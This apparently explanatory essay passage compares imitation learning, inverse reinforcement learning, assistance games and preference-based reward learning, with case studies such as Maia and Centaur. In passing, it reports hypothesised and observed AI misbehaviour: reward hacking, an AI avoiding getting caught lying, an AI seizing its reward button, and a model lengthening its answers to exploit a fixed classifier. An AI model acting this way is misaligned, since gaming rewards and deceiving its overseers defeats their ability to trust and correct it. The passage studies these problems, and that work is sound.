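A language model imitates simply by acting on its predictions. Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in people, because for a brain, hearing a sentence is different from moving the mouth to say it. Unlike people, who copy those they admire because they want to, a language model copies without wanting anything. Most of the people it copies are not ruthless, so its kindness is some evidence that it isn't ruthless either.

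The other is consequentialism, by which Byrnes means wanting certain outcomes and searching for whatever actions bring them about. Such a search is ruthless unless something in the objective prevents it. Even a mild objective like "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because the score drops only when a lie is caught.

If language models go on relying on imitation, they will stay mild but never get far past what people know, and somebody will eventually build another kind of AI that does. If developers find a way to get language models that far, it will be by adding consequentialism, and the models will stop being mild. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI but thinks the danger is the same either way.

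Byrnes illustrates what "far" means by imagining millions of AI systems sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humanity has done something similar, inventing writing, science and industry since 30,000 BC with no outside teacher. To do the same, the AI systems would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, because errors would build on errors if they kept whatever seemed right. If they tested ideas against an objective, then over the centuries that objective would account for more of what they had learned, and the human text they started from would account for less.

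Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitation is comparatively safe, but denies that it can achieve what is needed.

### Could a machine copy how people learn?

Several commenters on the dilemma thought it underrated imitation. People invent new fields, so a system that can't is a poor imitation of people. One commenter said that Byrnes was blaming the objective for the failings of current models. A better imitator would learn the process of discovery, and perhaps also the social instincts that keep human discoverers from being ruthless.

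Byrnes replied in the discussion and then at length in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He says a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe changed during that month well enough to learn a different subject that nobody has written about.

The argument uses a thought experiment. A deep Q network, which learns by trial and error, plays the video game *Breakout* and improves over a million steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns to predict each move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights, the parameters set in training, and let it play. Byrnes predicts that it will not go on to discover strategies that were absent from the Q network's play. The Q network improved by changing its weights at every step, and the transformer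 would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes with fixed weights. An imitator that could consider every possible algorithm would find the Q network's learning rule and run it, but no real computer can consider them all.

One commenter answered that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it can learn even when its weights are frozen. Byrnes asked what would happen if developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training text and then gave it a textbook on the subject. He argued that a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors make sense, but the model would have to process the whole book again for each word it produced, and notes would only add more text to process. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and that automating AI research might not require inventions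 as deep as linear algebra.

Another commenter offered a counterexample, an experiment in which a transformer trained to imitate a learning agent seemed to outperform it. Byrnes asked whether the transformer ever beat the agent's best score in the training data. The commenter rechecked the graph and conceded that it didn't show this. The discussion therefore didn't demonstrate that imitation can teach a machine how to learn, though it didn't rule out the possibility. Some of the obstacles Byrnes describes are specific to transformers and might not apply to a network with a large memory that it could rewrite as it ran.

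### Could reward build on human-like goals?

The other main objection accepts that reward training will be necessary but denies that it must erase the character a language model has already learned from people. One commenter put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" above 50%, provided that developers keep training that character throughout reinforcement learning. People interpret new experience through the values they already have, which tends to strengthen those values, and a machine might do the same. Byrnes answered that open-ended learning needs a source of truth outside the model, and that enough learning from it would overwhelm the character. But this assumes that the outside objective ends up supplying nearly all of the training, which the commenter's proposal was meant to prevent. How well the proposal would work is an empirical question.

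Other commenters asked why there should be only two explanations for impressive achievements. Byrnes said that if a third approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, he would have heard of it. This is weak support for a premise that the whole dilemma depends on. People are hard to reconcile with it, since they pursue goals, built a civilisation, and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes attributes their lack of ruthlessness to innate social drives in the brain's reward system, which nobody yet knows how to build into a machine.

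Reward hacking may also hold AI back until somebody solves it. A system that writes papers which merely look right isn't much use, so companies would have to fix the problem to make progress. Byrnes doubts this, because a company could tell its AI to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only once the money was in the bank. That would work until the AI could seize the button, but it wouldn't work for research on AI safety, where people disagree about which arguments are sound and the AI would learn to produce convincing ones.

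Byrnes's case therefore depends heavily on how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. In February 2026 he estimated that almost all of it does. Since then, language models trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and researchers have measured reward-seeking that grows during reinforcement learning. Byrnes has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pre-training, trained a model from scratch on automatically checked rewards, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He would probably also feel confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language.

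## The case for inferring what people want

The fitness assistant failed because somebody had to choose what it measured, and the block-stacking robot failed because it copied a person who could do things it couldn't. A third position tries to avoid both problems by treating people's behaviour as evidence of an objective. On this view only the objective matters, so a machine that infers it correctly may act quite unlike the people it observed.

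In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give a practical reason for inferring rewards, which is that they are hard to specify by hand. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance to pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but doubted that they could put a weight on each of these. In practice, engineers adjust such a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating rather than by reciting a reward function. Repeating the demonstrator's exact path wouldn't work, because traffic differs on every trip, so Abbeel and Ng have the machine learn the reward from demonstrations.

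### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that a policy would maximise, given the policy or recordings of its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they characterised every reward that makes a given policy optimal.

Their condition uses the value of a state, V(s), which is the total reward a person can expect from s onwards while following the policy π:

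V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′∣s, π(s)) V(s′)

P(s′∣s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from this equation. The reward R(s) is the same whatever the person does in s, so only the states that follow matter. The policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action a leads to better ones on average:

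Σ P(s′∣s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′∣s, a) V(s′)

Suppose a commuter at a junction always turns towards the office rather than the beach, and the trip ends at either place. The condition then requires only that the office's reward is at least as high as the beach's. Rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Since behaviour usually fits more than one reward, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

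### Matching what the trips add up to

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without knowing which reward is the right one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities the engineers can measure. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, the reward is w · φ(s). For any policy, add up each feature over the trip, discounting later steps, and average over the trips the policy might produce:

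μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The expected total reward is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for a policy whose totals match the demonstrator's:

1. Start with any policy and work out its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may sum to at most 1, which stops the margin from growing without limit.
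3. Stop if the margin is tiny.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy to maximise reward under those weights, work out its totals, and return to step 2.

Suppose that on a ten-minute trip, a driver spends 6 minutes in the middle lane and 2 minutes tailgating, while the starting policy spends 3 minutes in the middle lane and 6 minutes tailgating. Ignoring the discount, step 2 gives weights of 0.6 for each minute in the middle lane and −0.8 for each minute of tailgating. The driver scores 2 and the policy −3. A car trained on these weights stays in the middle lane for all 10 minutes and never tailgates. It scores 6, more than the driver, so these weights can't explain the driver's behaviour. The next weights are −0.65 and −0.76, and a car trained on them avoids both the middle lane and tailgating.

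A mixture of the three policies now matches the driver's averages exactly. The car follows the starting policy on a third of its trips, the middle-lane policy on half, and the last policy on a sixth, so it averages 6 minutes in the middle lane and 2 minutes of tailgating per trip. No single trip looks like the driver's, and on a third of them the car tailgates for 6 minutes. But the mixture scores as highly as the driver under any reward that is a weighted sum of these two features.

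Abbeel and Ng prove that the search always ends and that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the driver's real reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the car's shortfall is at most proportional to the discrepancy. The algorithm may never find the driver's actual weights.

Christiano points out in Arbital's essay on apprenticeship learning that this method still imitates the demonstrator directly. It never performs better than the demonstrator, and it reproduces every quirk that the features can measure, including the 2 minutes of tailgating. Abbeel and Ng also let a designer inspect the list of policies and pick one by hand, and a designer might well choose the car that never tailgates. The improvement would then come from the designer's judgement, since nothing in the demonstrations marks the tailgating as a mistake.

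### People who don't always choose the best option

Ng and Russell's condition has no room for a commuter who occasionally goes to the beach. Once a demonstrator behaves imperfectly, many different mixtures of policies can match the totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over routes that matches the totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. Their measure of this is entropy, −Σ P ln P, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The resulting formula makes better options exponentially more likely:

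P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(a′))

The sum runs over all available options. β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always chooses the best option when β is large. Ziebart and colleagues in effect set β to 1.

Suppose a person picks option A 80% of the time and option B 20%. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, which leaves exp(β(R(A) − R(B))) = 0.8/0.2 = 4. With β = 1, A's reward is higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 2, the gap would be half that, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller difference in reward to choose A as often. We can't infer the level of either reward from the choices, since adding 5 to both leaves the probabilities the same.

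Training reaches the same gap by adjusting the rewards repeatedly. If the rewards start equal, the model predicts A half the time. The person picks A more often, so training raises A's reward until the model predicts A 80% of the time.

A cloned system would pick B one time in five, as the person does, while a system that maximises the inferred reward would always pick A. That is an improvement if the B choices were slips, but a loss if the person likes variety. Maximising the inferred reward also doesn't remove bad habits. For the drivers who go 54 km/h 70% of the time and 50 km/h otherwise, the inferred reward is higher for speeding by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so a car that maximises it always speeds.

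Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips. Given the start and end of each of the other 7,403 trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This test used the inferred reward to predict drivers' routes, so success meant matching them. A navigation system could use the same weights to recommend a route that no driver in the data had taken.

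### When inference leads back to imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) examines what policy results when a system infers a reward in this way and then optimises it. In the paper's setting, the optimiser maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Suppose that, for the person with the 80/20 split, A has a reward of 1.39 and B a reward of 0. Always picking A scores 1.39, with no entropy. A coin toss also scores 1.39, half from reward and half from entropy. Picking A 80% of the time scores 1.61, the highest of any split, so optimising the inferred reward reproduces the person's behaviour.

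Ho and Ermon prove that this happens in general if the system may infer any reward function at all. The resulting policy takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does. In their proof, each action in each state has its own reward, and these rewards adjust until the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrator's.

With a penalty ψ on some reward functions, inference followed by optimisation finds the policy that minimises

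−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the policy and the demonstrator take each action in each state, and ψ*, a function derived from ψ, measures the difference between them. The choice of penalty therefore determines which departures from the demonstrator matter. If the penalty allows only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, the result is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method.

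Generative adversarial imitation learning comes from a different penalty, which turns the difference into the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Unlike KL divergence, it has the same value in both directions and is never infinite. For the car that always drives at 54 km/h, it is 0.23. For the car that matches the drivers 99% of the time and drives at 90 km/h the other 1%, it is only 0.007, so the measure does little to discourage a rare act that no person would commit.

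In each round of training, the classifier, in the role of Turing's interrogator, estimates D(s, a), the probability that action a in state s came from the system. The system then adjusts its policy to lower the average of ln D. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not class this method fully as inverse reinforcement learning, because the method never recovers the reward.

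Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks, using programs trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrators. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, their method equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60% of the demonstrator's performance. However, cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, and their method needed about as much practice in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn from reward.

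Their theorem means that inferring a reward isn't enough to take a machine beyond imitation. Something also has to prevent the reward from encoding every detail of what the person did. For the block-stacking robot, the engineers could make the reward depend only on whether the blocks end up stacked. If the robot also maximises that reward without the entropy term, it stacks the blocks every time, although the person dropped them in 5% of the demonstrations.

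### Wanting someone to have their coffee

A machine that infers a person's reward should not necessarily pursue that reward for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer that coffee is rewarding. If the robot adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person.

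They formalise this as an assistance game, a game for two players who both receive the person's reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each possible θ and updates them as it watches the person act. Both players see the state and each other's actions at every step, and both try to maximise the same discounted total reward. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it, without anyone programming either motive.

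Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an assistance game with a problem from economics, in which an employer has to design incentives because an employee has wishes of their own. The robot in an assistance game has no competing wishes, and the only obstacle is that it doesn't yet know what the person wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person performs a task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. This assumption fails if the person has a reason to teach. For example, a person teaching someone to make coffee may stop to show where the spare filters are, even though this slows the task down.

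Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the point with a game about office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert demonstration maximises the immediate reward, which means making two staples:

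| The person makes | Worth | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work, even though the robot wrongly treats the person's behaviour as an expert demonstration. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert demonstrator would do so only at exactly 0.5.

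They then simulated a person steering a robot across a grid on which some areas carried more reward than others. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstration designed to teach visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots that learned from the teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. The robots did best when they assumed a moderate β. If a robot assumes the person acts randomly, it learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it assumes the person acts perfectly, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that have the same best path.

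Solving an assistance game exactly also requires the person and the robot to agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in reality. The calculation is also hard, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed by using the person's knowledge of θ. Its method also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. The method made it possible to solve larger games, in which the person's best strategy still involved teaching.

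AssistanceZero, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025, applied the idea to a much larger problem. A user builds a structure in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without being told what the structure is. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list with a probability for each, so the assistant uses a neural network to predict the user's next actions and the rewards, and searches through possible futures, much as AlphaZero does in board games. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation and by standard reinforcement learning, and human participants needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. However, the user's goal is a fixed structure, which is much simpler than most things people want.

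### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person who can't perform a task may still be able to judge the result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on this idea. A user gives feedback on what the agent does, a reward model learns to predict the user's judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on the model. The user conveys what to achieve, and the agent works out how to do it. Leike and colleagues wanted machines to be able to find moves like one that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended. An agent trained to imitate people would be unlikely to play such a move, but a person can see afterwards that it won.

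For language models, the feedback usually consists of comparisons. A student asks how to email a professor about a late assignment, and the model writes two answers. One suggests apologising and proposing a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. A person marks the better answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give this example and the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x:

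P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and r is the score the reward model gives an answer. The formula is the same as Ziebart's with two options and β = 1, so if people prefer the polite answer 80% of the time, its score is again higher by 1.39. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

L = − E[ ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The developers then train the language model on these scores, usually with a penalty for straying from where it started.

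Zeng and colleagues show that learning from comparisons is closely related to learning from demonstrations. A demonstrator chooses one answer from everything they could have written, while a rater chooses between two answers they are given. Comparisons are generally cheaper to collect, and they also show which answers people consider worse. But when raters compare two pieces of advice before anyone has followed either, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, the reward model learns what looks good to raters.

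The formula also assumes that a single scale of scores can account for everyone's choices. Zeng and colleagues give a case in which it can't. Three people rank three answers:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | answer 3 | answer 1 | answer 2 |
| Person 2 | answer 2 | answer 3 | answer 1 |
| Person 3 | answer 1 | answer 2 | answer 3 |

Suppose three people each rank three answers, and two of them prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce these majority preferences, even though each person's ranking is consistent. One alternative is to predict the comparisons directly, without scores, and look for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. In a summarisation experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, a model trained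 this way won about 60% of comparisons with one trained on scores. Leike and colleagues' work concerns one agent and one user, and they treat whose preferences to learn as outside its scope.

### One errand or everything a person values

Christiano divides learning what a person wants into narrow and ambitious value learning. A narrow system learns what somebody is trying to do now, for instance that they want an appointment on Tuesday and don't want to inconvenience anyone. It helps with that rather than pursuing a very different plan that it has concluded would make the person's life go better. An ambitious system learns what the person wants in the long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow.

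Most of the methods above are narrow in practice. The taxi model learned about routes, and the Minecraft assistant learned about buildings. A narrow system's mistakes are usually easy to see, because the person is still there and knows what they asked for. An ambitious system might act for years on a subtle error, but it could also use abilities far beyond the person's own to find better goals than the person would have set.

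In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but leaves out the reasons and values behind the ranking. Someone who turns down a better-paid job to look after a parent may not have weighed money against duty on a common scale, and may deny that such a scale exists. Representing that choice with a single reward number assumes that it does. Rational choice theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a system that satisfied a cruel person's preferences perfectly would count as a success.

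"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards. For example, a taxi passenger in a hurry may sincerely prefer that the driver speed past a school, but a good driver refuses, and doesn't need a theory of the passenger's deeper values to do so. The proposal handles disagreement between people better than a single reward does, because people with different values can often agree on what a taxi driver should do. A machine would still have to infer what people meant by the standard they agreed to, because a written standard never covers every case.

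### Inferring a reward from example answers

Developers usually learn rewards from comparisons and use demonstrations only for supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, observe that writing text fits the reinforcement learning framework except that no reward is given. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried to learn the reward from demonstrations alone with a method called PARED. Despite the title, the demonstrations in their experiments came from other language models.

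In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. The model in training, a small Qwen model with about 3 billion parameters, answered the same prompts. PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the answer's length, and five numbers that describe its topics. A simple classifier learns to tell the examples from the model's answers from these numbers alone. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to that answer being an example. As the model changes, the researchers retrain the classifier on the model's recent answers.

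This is close to Ho and Ermon's method, but with a reward that people can read. The eight features also limit what the model can copy, as Abbeel and Ng's features did for the car. Another language model judged the results against the model's original answers, and Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small model from Google's Gemma family:

| Training | Qwen's win rate | Gemma's win rate |
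|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |

PARED improved both models after they had been fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so fine-tuning had evidently missed something in them. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone had a win rate of 64.6%, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone. For Qwen, learning how the demonstrations balanced the features worked much better than maximising two of the scores, but for Gemma the opposite was true. All the win rates exclude ties and come from a single judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths.

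Wiliński and colleagues also tried training the classifier once and leaving it fixed. It had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations, and the fine-tuned Qwen model exploited this. Its answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated a demonstration above one of the model's answers less than 8% of the time. The win rate was 58.1%, well below fine-tuning alone. Retraining the classifier kept the answers to about 650 tokens, because extra length stopped increasing the reward once it no longer made answers resemble the demonstrations. Removing length from the classifier's features worked about as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the classifier stayed fixed.

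## Cases where human-likeness is itself the goal

Wiliński and colleagues trained their models to resemble the demonstrations, but judged them by how often another language model preferred their answers. Resemblance was a means to better answers, and a method whose answers were preferred more often without it would have served them as well. Human-likeness is itself the goal if users would still choose a system that does what people would do over one that doesn't but serves every other aim better.

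An engineer simulating a city's traffic needs the simulated drivers to speed as people do, even though a passenger in a self-driving car would not want that habit copied. The engineer wants to learn how people drive, and simulated drivers that drove better than people would not serve that purpose.

### Chess moves that people would play

Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2005, and many players find them dull to play against and hard to learn from. Chess websites usually respond by limiting how many moves ahead a program searches. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether this limit makes a program play more like a person or only makes it play worse.

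One study measured how often chess programs chose the move that a person had played. It used games from the website Lichess, where the average player is rated about 1500, and took roughly 500,000 positions from each of nine skill levels between 1100 and 1900. Stockfish, the leading conventional program, matched people 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched. Its strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players. Leela, which learns by playing against itself as AlphaZero does, reached 46% at most. Weakening a program can therefore make it lose as often as a beginner without making it choose the moves a beginner would.

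McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a chess engine that has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They used behaviour cloning to train nine versions, one for each skill level, on 12 million games each. At their best, the versions matched 51% to 53% of human moves, and each was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did. Its accuracy at matching moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when the researchers let it search ahead before choosing, as Leela does to find strong moves.

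*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with one model trained on 169 million games. As *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains, the model receives both players' rating categories along with the position, so a user can ask the same network for a beginner's move or a strong player's. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

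| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, trained on sequences of moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

In this comparison, Maia and Maia-2 were given only the current position, while the other models were also given earlier moves. Allie's small gain suggests that search need not make a program less human-like, and other researchers have improved predictions slightly by keeping the search close to human play. Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's network design in Leela, where it raised the program's rating by more than 100 points, so the same design can serve either objective, depending on what it is trained on.

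A model published in November 2026 also takes account of the players' clocks. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that it beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were very short of time. Shuffling the clock data removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points, so the model had learned how people play when they hurry. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage because its training had left out positions where players were that short of time, but the new model was also slightly ahead under Maia-3's own test conditions.

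These percentages measure only how often a model's single best guess matches the player's move. Suppose that in one position 60% of players recapture a piece and 10% make each of four different blunders. A program that always recaptures never blunders and matches people 60% of the time, which is the highest possible score. A program that picks moves with the players' own probabilities is a more human-like opponent, because it blunders as often as they do, but it matches them only 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of the time.

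A student who plays chess against Maia to improve has no reason to prefer it to an inhuman opponent that teaches faster. But someone who wants to know what a player rated 1500 is likely to do in a certain position needs the move that player would make, even if a better move exists.

### Simulated participants in psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model designed to stand in for participants in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. The training loss covered only the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict those and not the surrounding text.

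On participants left out of the training data, Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and a loss of 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama did in experiments that were not in its training data, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the training data did not cover.

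Some of Centaur's successes would be failures in another kind of system. In one study, participants had to predict how others would act in simple economic games. Like the participants, Centaur predicted people well (64% accuracy) and artificial agents badly (35%). Conversely, exceptional memory would be welcome in an assistant but is a defect in a simulated participant. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times.

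Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which participants choose repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward more often until the odds reverse halfway through. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices and switches once. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, but when it does the task itself, it never switches, even after the odds reverse.

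When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted people's choices less well but adapted more appropriately. They found the same weakness in the horizon task, where people choose between two options either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they have time to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored about as much as people in this task and earned a similar average reward, 54.1 points to people's 52.8. The two groups used different measures, and a similar average can hide a different pattern of choices. But their findings on exploration also conflict, and nobody has resolved this.

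Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur follows the instructions it reads. They chose the four tasks on which it predicted people best and replaced the instructions with one to always answer "J". A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of past choices, it still outperformed those models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

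Centaur makes some use of the instructions, since its predictions were worse in every altered version. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that a test of four tasks doesn't refute the general approach but shifts the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders.

An imperfect simulator may be good enough for some purposes. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between two products described by several ratings. The agents designed experiments to separate two rival theories, ran them on the simulator Centaur instead of on human participants, and rewrote the theory that did worse. They repeated this 25 times. The researchers then tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. In predicting the share of people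 who would choose a product, the better theory was typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 points for the textbook theories the agents had started from.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that Centaur only had to resemble people in the respects on which the rival theories disagreed. They expect closer resemblance to matter more as theories converge, or as experiments differ more from Centaur's training data. Even a simulator, then, doesn't need to resemble people in every way. Its purpose determines which features of human behaviour it must reproduce, and it must match people on those features even where it could outperform them.

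Training a model to be useful tends to make it worse at simulating people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants to compare language models before and after developers had turned them into assistants. The assistants were worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average loss of human-likeness was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it is growing. Among instruction-trained models in Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details barely helped it predict that individual.

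### Partners for people

Ying and colleagues argue that people can coordinate more easily, and with less mental effort, with a machine that behaves like a person, because they are practised at guessing what other people will do. These are reasons to want a predictable partner, which need not be human-like. A lift is predictable, and a car that always signals and leaves the same gap may be easier to anticipate than a human driver.

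In 2019, Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues studied cooperation using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put onions into pots, plate the soup and deliver it for a joint score. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with people. In one kitchen, the agents had learned to use only one of the two pots. When a human partner filled the other pot, the agent stood waiting by the first.

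The researchers then cloned the behaviour of people they had recorded playing together, and used reinforcement learning to train a new agent with the clone as its partner. This agent cooperated better with real people than the agents trained with copies of themselves, and it had learned to use both pots. Its own objective was the joint score, but training with a human-like partner prepared it for what people do.

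Even the practice partner may not need to be human-like. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues again had agents practise with copies of themselves, but across a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens rather than one. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods did. Agents don't keep a habit such as using only one pot when the kitchen keeps changing. Both experiments used a simple game with a clear score, and some kinds of cooperation, such as negotiation, may require more knowledge of people. But when a team has a shared goal, people have no reason to prefer a more human-like partner to a more helpful one.

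### When people may be the standard

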